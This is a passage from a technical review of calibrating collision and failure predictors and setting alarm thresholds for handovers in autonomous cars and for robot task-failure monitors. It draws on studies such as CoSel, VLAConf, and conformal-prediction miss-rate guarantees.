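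At least one recent collision monitor seems to be limited mainly by how poorly it ranks dangerous moments above safe ones. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) set each monitor's threshold to produce a chosen rate of false alarms. With one false alarm every two minutes, the paper's own monitor detected between 33.6% and 54.0% of collision episodes. With one every 30 seconds, it detected between 70.9% and 83.9%. Recalibrating the monitor's outputs with a function that preserves their order would not change these figures, because the threshold would move with the outputs. The 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

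### Choosing a threshold when the error is unknown

An engineer may know only the maximum error in the predictions, not its direction. For this case, Rothblum and Yona propose the threshold that minimises the worst-case regret. Regret is the difference in net benefit between the chosen threshold and the best one in hindsight, and the worst case is the largest regret across all predictors and populations consistent with the stated error.

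In their introductory example, a treatment is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 5%, and one patient has a predicted risk of 4%. Doctors who trusted the prediction would not treat that patient. But if the true risk is higher than predicted, the patient loses much more from going untreated than a healthy patient would lose from needless treatment.

Suppose no prediction is wrong by more than α, and doctors treat patients above a threshold j when the correct threshold for true risks is t. A patient just below j could have a true risk as high as j + α, so leaving that patient untreated could cause a regret proportional to j + α − t. A patient just above j could have a true risk as low as j − α, so treating that patient could cause a regret proportional to t − (j − α). If α is smaller than t, these worst-case regrets are equal at j = t, so the doctors should keep the threshold at t. If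 α is larger than t, the regret from treating is capped at t, because a risk can't be negative. The two regrets are equal when j + α − t = t, which gives j = 2t − α.

The same reasoning applies near 100%, which gives the full rule for a maximum calibration error of α:

| Correct threshold for true risks, t | Threshold for the predictions |
|---|---|
| Up to α/2 | 0 |
| α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| α to 1 − α | t |
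| 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 |

With t = 5% and errors of up to 7 points, the threshold drops to 3%, so a patient with a predicted risk of 4% gets the treatment. With errors of up to 5 points, the threshold stays at 5% and the same patient doesn't get the treatment.

If α is instead a limit on the expected calibration error, the threshold is again t when t is between α and 1 − α. When t is below α, the threshold is 1 + α − α/t, or the smallest possible prediction if that is larger. When t is above 1 − α, it is αt/(1 − t), up to a maximum of 1. The threshold changes much more abruptly in this version because a small average error can include large errors for a few patients. With t = 5%, a limit of 5.1 percentage points lowers the threshold to 3.1%, and a limit of 5.3 points lowers it to the smallest possible prediction.

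For the car, the rule for average error does too little and the rule for maximum error does too much. The predictor with odds three times too high has an ECE of 0.14 points, well under 0.5, so the rule for average error leaves the threshold at 0.5% and the car loses 4,800. The predictor's maximum error is 26 points, in the windows with a 30% risk, so the rule for maximum error sets the threshold to zero. The car then requests a handover in every window, for a net value of −82,000. Any maximum error of 1 point or more has this result when t is 0.5%.

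The recommendation makes sense in the worst case. Requesting a handover in every window can lose at most 1 per window, the loss from an unnecessary handover. Not requesting one would lose 8.2 in a window with a true risk of 4.6%, which the earlier error bound for the cart allows at a prediction of 0.5%. But the worst-case calculation ignores the fact that nearly all windows are safe, which an engineer who has a log knows. The analysis is more useful as a guide to how accurate the predictions need to be. For a small error α, the worst regret per window at threshold t is α/t, in units of one handover, so the same error can cause 40 times as much regret at a threshold of 0.5% as at one of 20%.

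Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. The threshold based on average error improved decisions when the model had few training examples, but reduced the model's benefit when it had more and the assumed error was too large. The threshold based on maximum error often made decisions worse, because the largest errors were in a few high-risk patients but the threshold changed decisions for low-risk ones. In another test, the model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and using it was harmful at some thresholds. Assuming an average error of 20 points largely eliminated that harm.

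These results, like those of Van Calster and Vickers and of Hoessly, come from medicine. The formulas also apply to handovers because they depend only on counts, probabilities and how bad each kind of error is. The typical numbers don't carry over, since few medical thresholds are as low as 0.5% and few of the predicted events are as rare as one in 1,100. A doctor also makes one decision per patient, while a car decides again every few seconds about the same hazard, and its driver may stop responding after too many false alarms.

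### Measured errors in driving and robotics

*CoSel* (Li, Que et al., 2026) measured the gap between predicted collision risk and observed collision frequency in simulated driving. CoSel uses the car's sensors and roadside units to predict the paths of other road users, then estimates the risk of each trajectory the car could follow over the next four seconds. If the planned trajectory's risk exceeds 30%, CoSel normally switches to a safer one. This threshold works like a handover threshold, except that crossing it changes the car's plan instead of handing over control.

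To test the probabilities, Li and colleagues took 5,962 moments from towns that they had not used for training and calculated the risk of 15 constant-speed trajectories at each. They then checked which trajectories would have touched another road user:

| Predicted risk | Observed collision frequency |
|---|---|
| 35% | 24% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 57% |

The predicted odds in this range are about twice as high as they should be, and Li and colleagues put the effective threshold at about 20%. They attribute part of the error to treating road users as independent when their movements are related. A sensible planner would also never choose many of the constant-speed trajectories, so the frequencies could differ for the trajectories the car follows.

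At the bottom of the scale, the predictions are too low rather than too high. Of the trajectories with a predicted risk of exactly zero, 2.9% ended in a collision, or 7.1% when the car had only its own sensors. Both rates are far above a handover threshold of 0.5%, but lowering the threshold wouldn't catch these trajectories, because a predicted risk of zero is below any positive threshold. When Li and colleagues replaced the predicted paths with the true ones, 1.8% of zero-risk trajectories still ended in a collision, so better motion prediction would remove only part of the problem. Predictions of zero risk were less harmful in closed-loop driving. CoSel had 31 collisions with other road users on the main test routes, and the predicted risk was above zero at some point in the last three seconds before each one.

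The choice of threshold also changed how early the warnings came. Li and colleagues replayed recorded drives with different limits. In 11 of the scenarios the car had hit something, and six others contained no conflict:

| Risk limit | Collisions flagged in advance (of 11) | Median lead time | Steps flagged in conflict-free scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 5.85 s | 11.4% |
| 20% | 10 | 4.75 s | 6.5% |
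| 30% | 9 | 2.30 s | 5.4% |
| 40% | 8 | 1.90 s | 3.8% |
| 50% | 8 | 1.90 s | 3.3% |

Judging by the measured frequencies, a true risk of 30% corresponds to an output a little above 40%. Because of this overestimate, CoSel flags about one more collision and gives 0.4 seconds more notice than a calibrated predictor with the same limit would, although 11 scenarios are too few to be sure of either. A difference of two or three seconds in notice, as between the limits of 20% and 30%, could decide whether a driver responds to a handover in time, but counting only misses and false alarms would not show it.

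Robots that navigate among pedestrians sometimes overestimate the risk of collision and sometimes underestimate it. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) reports that several studies of planners with a limit on collision probability found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed, which means the planners were too cautious. A robot that greatly overestimates the risk may find no acceptable path through a crowd and stop moving, which is known as the freezing robot problem. If a robot is too certain about where people are, it can hit someone even though its predicted collision probability is within the limit.

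Assuming too much uncertainty can also make the predicted risk too low, an effect Serfling and colleagues call probability dilution. Suppose a robot will hit a pedestrian if their positions are within half a metre of each other in both directions, and its best estimate puts the pedestrian exactly in its path. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, the collision probability is 47%. If the robot's software wrongly assumes 6 metres, the probability is spread over such a large area that only 0.44% falls in the robot's path. This is below a handover threshold of 0.5%, so the robot carries on. If the assumed uncertainty varies from one moment to the next, a lower threshold can't correct this, because the moments with the most exaggerated uncertainty may get the lowest predicted risks.

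## Turning window-by-window probabilities into alarms over a drive

The calibrated predictor in the 278-hour log requested a handover in 2,000 windows, or 7.2 an hour. A driver might hear far fewer alarms, because dangerous windows often follow one another. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of ten-second windows. An hour has 360 windows, so if the false alarms are independent, the driver gets an average of 3.6 an hour. If they instead come in runs of six, perhaps because low sun blinds the camera for a minute at a time, the driver gets one long alarm every 100 minutes on average.

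| | Independent windows | Runs of six windows |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with a false alarm, per hour | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Separate false alarms per hour | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Separate false alarms per 100 km, at 72 km/h | 5 | 0.8 |
| Hours without a false alarm | 3% | 55% |

Calibration doesn't determine which column applies, because it compares predicted probabilities with failure frequencies regardless of window order. Shuffling a drive's windows would leave the reliability diagram unchanged but could multiply the number of separate alarms.

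### Alarms per window, per hour and per kilometre

To convert a false-alarm rate per window into separate alarms, the engineer needs to know how long a typical alarm lasts:

false alarms per hour = (share of windows with a false alarm) × (windows per hour) / (average run length in windows).

Dividing the hourly false-alarm rate by the average speed gives false alarms per kilometre. A rate of 3.6 an hour is 12 per 100 km in town at 30 km/h, but 3 per 100 km on a motorway at 120 km/h. A rate per kilometre therefore makes monitors tested on fast roads look better.

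The run length matters most when windows overlap. Kuhn's predictors produce ten outputs a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 false outputs an hour. But each three-second window shares 97% of its data with the one before, so false outputs tend to come in runs. If a typical run lasts five seconds, or 50 outputs, the driver hears about seven false alarms an hour. The run length has to be measured on continuous drives, since a random sample of windows doesn't show it.

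Some studies count false alarms per episode, meaning a short stretch of driving or one attempt at a task. This rate is hard to interpret without the length of the episodes. If an episode has n independent windows, each with a false-alarm rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 10-second windows and f = 1%, this is 5.9% for a one-minute episode and 97% for an hour-long one. If all the windows in an episode always agree, the chance is 1% for both.

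### Risk over the horizon and risk in the next instant

Some models estimate a hazard, the probability that a failure happens in the next short interval, given that none has happened yet. If the forecast hazards for the next n intervals are h₁ to hₙ, the probability of a failure within the horizon is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

This works for hazards, because each hazard already assumes that the car has been safe until then, but not for the separate chances of being unsafe at each step.

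A threshold set for the risk over ten seconds is wrong for the hazard per quarter-second. A 0.5% risk over ten seconds corresponds to a steady hazard of 0.05% per second, or 0.0125% per quarter-second. If an engineer applied the 0.5% threshold to the quarter-second hazard, the car would not raise an alarm until its ten-second risk reached about 18%.

The hazard is also rarely steady. If it is 0.01% for the next second and doubles each second after that, the ten-second risk is 9.9%, but an engineer who assumed a constant hazard would calculate 0.1%. With a threshold of 0.05% per second, the handover request would come three seconds later than a good ten-second forecast would allow.

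Hazards are better for counting failures, since their sum over a drive is the expected number of failures when each failure ends an episode. Summing ten-second probabilities calculated every second would count each failure about ten times.

### Warnings before drivers disengage

Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset can show how the choice of denominator affects a real alarm. Its clips come from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, and each covers the ten seconds before and after a disengagement. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, although the median gap was only 0.08 seconds.

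Wang and Zhou tested alarms on 1,887 episodes in which the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in an observed disengagement. They followed each episode for up to three seconds and estimated the hazard of disengagement for every quarter-second interval. They based the estimates on the closing speed, the looming (closing speed divided by the gap), and how the looming compared with what it would have been if an average human driver had controlled the car for the last second. Adding this comparison raised the area under the ROC curve only from 0.756 to 0.765.

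With a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of intervals, the model gave them in 5.3% of intervals and in 10.0% of the episodes without a disengagement (Wang and Zhou call these episodes windows). The episodes average nine intervals, so independent false alarms would have affected nearly 40% of them. The actual share was much lower because the false alarms were concentrated in a few episodes. At the same threshold, the model detected 57.1% of disengagements.

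They also set thresholds for whole episodes:

| Target for false alarms | Episodes with a false alarm | Disengagements detected | Detected at least 1 second ahead | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% | 1.00 s |
| 5% | 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% | 1.25 s |
| 10% | 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% | 1.25 s |

Allowing five times as many false alarms roughly doubled the share of disengagements detected at least a second ahead, but hardly changed the median lead time. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings of events the model already detected, but it also adds last-moment detections of events the model had missed. The median covers only detected events, so these late detections pull it down. The share of all events detected with enough time to respond is therefore more informative than the median.

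All of these median lead times are shorter than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but they could not have been much longer because each episode was limited to three seconds. The results don't show how early a model could predict a failure, because most disengagements are probably not failures.

The false-alarm rates don't convert to alarms per hour either, because Wang and Zhou sampled particular episodes instead of continuous driving. At the 5% setting, a car that met 20 such episodes an hour would give about one false alarm an hour, while a car that met 200 in heavy traffic would give more than ten.

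### When waiting is better than an early request

The break-even formula assumes each window is the last chance to request a handover. But if the car can wait another second, the extra data may show whether the danger is real.

Suppose 1,000 situations each have a 1% risk of failure. A second later, the risk has risen to 10% in 100 of them and fallen to zero in the rest. With the earlier figures (a cost of 1 for a handover and 250 for a failure, and 80% of handovers successful), requesting a handover immediately in all 1,000 situations costs 1,000 and avoids 2,000 in expected failure costs. Waiting a second and requesting a handover only in the 100 riskier situations costs 100. This avoids the same 2,000 if the shorter notice doesn't lower the success rate, and waiting remains the better choice as long as more than 44% of handovers succeed.

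Waiting is clearly worthwhile here for a fallback controller that responds at once. For a driver, it depends on how much notice remains. By the earlier estimate for light traffic, 72% of handovers succeed with seven seconds' notice, but only about 1% with five.

### Persistence rules, smoothing and separate on and off thresholds

Engineers can also wait by rule. A persistence rule requests a handover only after several consecutive outputs above the threshold. Suppose that a predictor produces one output a second, and that in a typical hour its false alarms consist of six that last one second, two that last five seconds and one that lasts 20:

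| Consecutive outputs required | False alarms per hour | Lead time for a failure first flagged 7 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 s |
| 3 | 3 | 5 s |
| 6 | 1 | 2 s |

Requiring three outputs removes two-thirds of the false alarms, but by the same estimate nearly every handover to a driver would come too late. The rule also does little about long false alarms, such as those caused by a minute of low sun.

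Persistence can raise precision even when the window predictions are calibrated. Suppose 1,000 windows each have a predicted failure probability of 4%, and 40 of them fail. If 400 of these windows begin a new alarm and only 1% of them fail, while 6% of the other 600 fail, the overall rate is still 4%, but the risk when an alarm starts is only 1%. Engineers should therefore measure the failure rate in windows where a handover request begins, as well as across all windows with the same prediction.

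Smoothing replaces each output with an average of recent ones, which can delay real alarms and prolong false ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.5%, the normal output is 0.1%, and the average covers the last five outputs, one per second. If the predicted risk rises to 2% and stays there, the average passes the threshold one second late. A single faulty output of 10% raises the average to 2.1% and keeps the alarm on for five seconds instead of one. Averaging the log odds instead keeps the faulty output from triggering an alarm, since the smoothed probability reaches only 0.26%, but the alarm for the real rise then comes two seconds late.

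Separate on and off thresholds keep an alarm from repeatedly stopping and restarting. If the output goes 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.7%, 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.2%, a single threshold of 0.5% produces three alarms. An alarm that starts at 0.5% and stops only below 0.25% sounds once. The lower off threshold neither delays the first handover request nor prevents a false one. It reduces the number of alarms from three to one but raises the number of outputs with an active alarm from three to five, so the alarm rate improves if measured per hour but worsens per window. The off threshold can also determine when the car offers to drive again after a handover, and a low one keeps the person driving for longer.

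### Why a maximum or an average needs its own calibration

It is tempting to summarise a drive by its highest predicted probability. However, the maximum of several calibrated probabilities isn't itself calibrated, even when they all refer to the same outcome. Suppose that a robot attempts a task 1,000 times, and that a monitor predicts the chance of eventual failure at the start and again halfway:

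| Attempts | At the start | Halfway | Observed failures | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 4% | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| 500 | 10% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 13% |

The monitor's predictions at the start and halfway through are both calibrated. At the start, it predicts a 10% chance of failure for every attempt, and 100 of the 1,000 fail. Halfway through, it correctly separates the safer attempts from the riskier ones. But the maximum of the two predictions is still 10% for the safer attempts, only 4% of which fail, because it keeps the first prediction even after the monitor lowers it. If the monitor continued until the outcome was certain, the prediction for every failed attempt would reach 100%, so every attempt that peaked at 40% would have succeeded.

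The highest window prediction can also greatly underestimate the risk over a drive if each window refers to a different possible failure. If an hour contains 360 independent windows, each with a 0.1% risk, the highest prediction is 0.1%, but the chance of at least one failure is 30%.

The average in the table is also too close to the base rate, because it still includes the uninformative first prediction. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar effect in robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) converts camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Some VLAs choose each movement from a list of options and give each option a probability. Zollo and Zemel used these probabilities to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed.

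Averaging this estimate over all the steps so far improved the Brier score throughout the task but generally made the ECE worse. The average separated successes from failures better, but it remained much too high for failing attempts. Averaging only the last five steps was most useful around the middle of the task.

The remedy is to take the maximum or average of the window probabilities, then recalibrate it against the outcome of the whole attempt. The recalibration data must use the same rule and time span as the alarm, since a maximum over ten minutes tends to be higher than a maximum over one minute.

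### Predicting a robot's success throughout an attempt

Another approach is to train a predictor to give the correct probability at every moment of an attempt. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) score such a predictor with a sequential Brier score. This is the ordinary Brier score calculated separately at each step t, by averaging (f(hₜ) − y)² over all attempts. Here f(hₜ) is the predicted probability of success given the history so far, and y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails.

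Because the Brier score is proper, the best prediction at each step is the true chance of success given everything observed so far. In reinforcement learning, this is the value function of a task that pays a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove the link and use it to borrow a training method, temporal-difference learning:

1. Choose a recorded attempt with a known outcome.
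2. At every step except the last, compare the model's prediction with the prediction for the next step from a temporarily frozen copy of the model.
3. At the last step, compare the prediction with the actual outcome.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the sum of the squared differences, and update the frozen copy from time to time.

The more obvious method compares the prediction at every step with the final outcome. Suppose ten attempts pass through a state in which the robot has a loose grip on a cup, and four of them fail. One of the six successes began from an unusual starting position. Training on final outcomes would suggest that this position has a failure risk of zero. Temporal-difference training gives it a risk of about 40%, because it leads to the loose grip. Temporal-difference training makes better use of scarce data, but it can introduce an error if the starting position affects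 the outcome in a way that the later prediction misses.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared their method with SAFE, a detector from 2025 that predicts failure from a VLA's internal features. For a version of SAFE with a recurrent network, these are the results on tasks that were not in the training data:

| VLA and test | Brier score, SAFE | Brier score, temporal difference | ROC area, SAFE | ROC area, temporal difference |
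|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0, simulated | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| OpenVLA, physical arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in five of the six tests but the ranking in only three, so it seems to help more with the size of the probabilities than with telling failures from successes. In the last test, half of the attempts failed, so a constant prediction of 50% would have scored 0.25. On new tasks, SAFE scored worse than that, and the new method scored only slightly better.

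The physical tests are more convincing than the simulated ones. A simulated attempt ended when the robot succeeded and otherwise ran to a time limit, and the researchers compared attempts at the same fraction of their length. The halfway point therefore usually came later in a failed attempt than in a successful one, and a network that tracks time could use this difference to predict failure. The Brier scores still improved in the physical tests, where all attempts at a given task had the same length.

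Internal features weren't always necessary. For OpenVLA in simulation, a temporal-difference model given only the action probabilities scored 0.197 on new tasks, better than the 0.218 with internal features. This could help a company whose supplier doesn't give access to the VLA's internals.

A car's drive has no natural end at which it succeeds or fails, but the same idea can apply to a fixed time horizon. The predicted probability of a failure within ten seconds should equal, on average, the probability predicted one second later of a failure within nine seconds, or 100% if the failure has already happened. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested only robot arms, so it is unclear whether this would work for failures as rare as a car's.

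### How well robot monitors transfer to new tasks

A predictor that works on new tasks may still fail on a new robot. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved a predictor from simulation to a different physical arm without retraining it, the area under the ROC curve was 0.54, close to chance. The Brier score was 0.413, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

Zollo and Zemel mostly tested the probability before the robot's first movement. They improved it by averaging over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which cut the ECE by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. They also propose a separate logistic correction for each direction of movement. They tested recalibration by randomly splitting attempts at the same set of tasks, so the test doesn't show whether a correction would work for new tasks.

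In their study of timing, calibration improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or got worse. This shows a weakness in using action probabilities at all: a robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still assign a high probability to its next movement, even though the task can no longer succeed.

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures how familiar each state is from successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task, so it doesn't need action probabilities, which many newer VLAs don't provide. It assigns every demonstration step a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict that list. For a state that occurs n times, the best prediction is the average of its n random lists, whose squared size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar state. *VLAConf* then takes the running average or maximum of these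 scores and converts it into a success probability with logistic scaling, correctly recalibrating after aggregation.

On one VLA in simulation, VLAConf had an area under the ROC curve of 0.876 and a Brier score of 0.068, against 0.094 for a constant prediction of the success rate. The constant prediction had the lower ECE, 0.017 against 0.062. These figures come from the halfway point of each attempt. For successful attempts, Huang and colleagues measured progress up to the moment of success, which isn't known in advance. VLAConf also receives the step number, so some of its advantage may again come from failed attempts being longer.

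VLAConf also did well on simulated tasks with changed objects, lighting and camera positions, but Huang and colleagues recalibrated it using labelled outcomes from each set of changed tasks. The familiarity score therefore remained informative, but they did not test whether the old probabilities would still have been correct. On a physical robot, VLAConf's Brier scores for three tasks were 0.053, 0.155 and 0.271. Always predicting each task's success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, though an engineer would know those rates only afterwards.

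Without help, a robot succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts. One short simulated handover to an expert controller in the 10% of attempts that VLAConf rated riskiest raised this to 94.7%. Handovers in 30% of attempts raised it to only 92.0%, though the difference between 10% and 30% could be chance. Huang and colleagues chose the riskiest attempts by their maximum score over the full recording, which is known only after an attempt ends, so a robot would need a threshold set in advance to do the same during a task.

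Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calibrate an alarm threshold but do not claim that their score is a probability. They choose the threshold to meet two targets per attempt: a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected before they happen. They train their monitor on only the part of each failed attempt before the failure, so that it learns warning signs rather than what a failed task looks like.

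On familiar tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues' method met both its false-alarm target and its early-detection target in every run where it found an acceptable threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the target, and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. Two other ways to set the threshold met their false-alarm targets in at most 21% of runs on new tasks. But Podolinsky and colleagues' method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, and excluding those runs may have removed the hardest cases from its results.

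Early detection itself also transferred only partly. Podolinsky and colleagues measured it by the area under a curve of early detections against false alarms, for false-alarm rates up to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms equally often in successful and failed attempts would score at most 20%:

| Test | Familiar tasks | New tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar skills and objects | 67.0% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
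| New skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% |
| Physical robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

An engineer can calculate a minimum precision from both targets and the robot's failure rate. In the simulated tests, it was 58% to 71%. As with Kuhn's predictor, this minimum would be far lower if failures were rare.

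## Guaranteeing a miss rate without calibrated probabilities

If the only requirement is that a car misses no more than 5% of failures, an engineer can set the threshold from the scores of past failures, without knowing how likely a failure is in any window. The score can be a probability, an anomaly score or any other number that tends to be higher before a failure. This method is called conformal prediction, and Mao and colleagues used it to bound calibration error.

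### A threshold from past failures

Suppose that the engineer has n recorded failures, with one score for each, and wants to miss at most a share ε of new ones. The rule has three steps:

1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Let k be the whole part of ε(n + 1).
3. Request a handover whenever the score is at or above the k-th lowest. If k is zero, request one in every window.

With 19 failures and ε = 5%, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The car misses the next failure only if its score is lower than that, which would make it the lowest of 20. If each of the 20 is equally likely to be the lowest, the probability of a miss is 1/20, or 5%. With 99 failures, k is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The car misses the next failure only if its score is among the lowest five of 100, so the probability is again 5%.

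Adding 1 to n matters when failures are few. An engineer with 20 failures might choose the highest threshold that catches 19 of them, which is the second-lowest score. The chance of missing the next failure would then be 2/21, or 9.5%.

The argument requires the new failure to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 failures is equally likely. Independent failures recorded under the same conditions are exchangeable. Several windows before the same lane departure count as one failure. The engineer can't use failures from the predictor's training data, which probably score higher than new ones.

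A log from cars that already request handovers causes a different problem, because it leaves out the failures that handovers prevented. The failures still in the log all have low scores, so a threshold set on them would be far too low, and the car would request a handover almost constantly.

The rule doesn't use safe windows, so the guarantee still holds if failures become more or less common, provided the windows before failures look the same. A calibrated probability would have to be corrected for the new base rate. An engineer can also collect failures on difficult roads, as long as the mix of failures stays realistic.

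### Driver warnings and robot grasps

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this rule on recorded drives. The program Trajectron++ predicted where other road users would go. The score was the predicted distance to them, adjusted so that those ahead of the car counted as closer. A situation was classed as unsafe if the same adjusted distance, calculated from the real movements, fell below a limit.

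Their version rounds k up instead of down, so it guarantees a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(n + 1). With 50 failures, an engineer who needs a miss rate of at most 5% has to set ε to about 3%. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 failures for a 5% limit. They also prove that very small samples force many false alarms, however good the score is. With nine failures and a 5% limit, any rule that uses only the order of the scores must raise an alarm in at least half of safe cases.

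The two datasets were nuScenes, with 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and one from Lyft, with about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. The researchers took one trajectory from each scene to keep the examples exchangeable, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples to set the threshold, the average miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. But the nuScenes calibration sets had only about 105 scenes, so about half or more of those scenes counted as unsafe. The definition of unsafe must have included many ordinary encounters, and real failures could be harder to separate from safe driving.

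Luo and colleagues also tested a robot gripper, using a network's predicted probability that a grasp would succeed. They wanted an alarm before each failed grasp:

| Target miss rate | Observed miss rate | False alarms among successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

If only 1% of grasps failed, these rates would give a precision of about 8% in the first row and 19% in the second.

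### Learning from a person who stops the robot

The rule can also work when nobody can define failure explicitly. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a robot, often in simulation, and stops any run that looks unsafe. The last state of each stopped run becomes an example of an error. The alarm sounds when the robot's current state is close enough to the nearest recorded error, relative to its distance from the nearest state in a safe run.

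Errors are too scarce to divide between building this score and setting its threshold, so Feldman and colleagues use all of them for both. They score each error by its distance to the nearest other error, because its distance to itself would be zero. They sort these N distances from smallest to largest and use the one at position (1 − ε)(N + 1), rounded up, as the maximum distance for an alarm. With 25 errors and ε = 20%, this is the 21st-smallest distance. They prove that the system misses, on average, at most a share ε of new errors, even though it uses the same data twice.

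The guarantee covers a whole run, although the alarm checks the robot's state at every step. A run that fails ends at its first unsafe state, which is exchangeable with the recorded errors, so the alarm sounds there with probability at least 1 − ε. Checking earlier states can only add detections, but in a safe run each check is another chance of a false alarm.

An alarm raised only at the unsafe state still counts as a detection, even though it leaves no lead time. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking the state several steps before the failure. For a car, an engineer could record the score seven seconds before each past failure and use those scores to set the threshold. The limit on misses would then apply to requests made at least seven seconds before a failure.

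In the first test, a simulated drone flew to a goal past obstacles that its planner had no information about. Feldman and colleagues built the alarm 20 times, each time with 25 unsafe flights and a varying number of safe ones, and tested it on 500 flights. At every setting, the average share of flights that became unsafe without an alarm stayed within the guaranteed limit of ε times the share of flights that fail. Using distances to both errors and safe states produced fewer false alarms than using either alone. A random forest, a standard classifier, did about as well when the researchers gave safe and unsafe flights equal total weight in training.

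In one example with ε = 20%, the drone crashed in 52% of flights without the alarm and in 4% of 50 flights when any alarm ended the flight. The guarantee allowed crashes in up to about 10% of flights (20% of 52%). This test favors the alarm, because ending a flight removes the danger but also the chance to reach the goal.

With a backup planner taking over after an alarm, the drone still collided in 14% of 50 flights at ε = 10%, although the guarantee limits failures without an alarm to about 5%. Some of these collisions probably followed an alarm, since the guarantee doesn't cover what the backup planner does next. In a larger test with 500 flights per setting, the collision rate was close to ε times the original failure rate.

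A second test used a drone that steers through a gate by camera. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four methods of compressing the images. The simplest methods had the lowest false-alarm rates, probably because the more complex ones had too little data or had learned from unrelated images.

### When failures stop being exchangeable

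Feldman and colleagues also changed where the drone started, which changed how often it hit the obstacles on each side of the room. With a target of 5%, the miss rate stayed near 5% as long as the recorded errors included both sides. It rose sharply when the recorded errors included only one side and the drone began hitting obstacles on the other. If half of a car's new failures are of a kind missing from the calibration set, and no failure of that kind triggers an alarm, the miss rate is about 52% instead of 5%.

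A change in the driving program can have the same effect. When the researchers made the drone's planner avoid the flagged states at all times, the drone still crashed in 32% of flights, because errors moved to the corners of obstacles, where few had been recorded. The backup planner avoided this problem by leaving the original program in control until an alarm went off. Adaptive conformal methods can respond to some changes by adjusting the threshold as new outcomes arrive, but they work only if those outcomes can be observed.

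### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5% limit applies to the miss rate averaged over all the calibration sets an engineer could have collected. The true miss rate for a particular set can be much higher. If failures are independent and their scores have no ties, about 1 in 20 calibration sets of 19 failures gives a threshold that misses more than 14.6% of new failures. With 99 failures per set, the figure is 9%.

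The results from Luo and colleagues show similar variation. The standard deviation between splits of the Lyft data is 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the 6% target. They report this as a variance of 0.0014, which they describe as very low. Part of the spread comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test set.

A manufacturer may want 95% confidence that its own threshold misses no more than 5% of failures. Luo and colleagues use a general formula for this stronger guarantee, which requires about 600 failures, but a direct calculation requires only 59. If the threshold is the lowest of n independent failure scores, the chance that its true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. The stronger guarantee therefore needs about three times as many failures as a guarantee on the average miss rate.

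The limit also applies only to the average across scenes. Suppose 90% of failures happen by day, when the alarm misses 1% of them, and 10% happen at night, when it misses 41%. The overall miss rate is 5%, but the alarm is unreliable at night. An engineer can set a separate threshold for each type of scene, but each threshold needs at least 19 failures from that type of scene. Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet, where one storm could cause many misses in the same hour.

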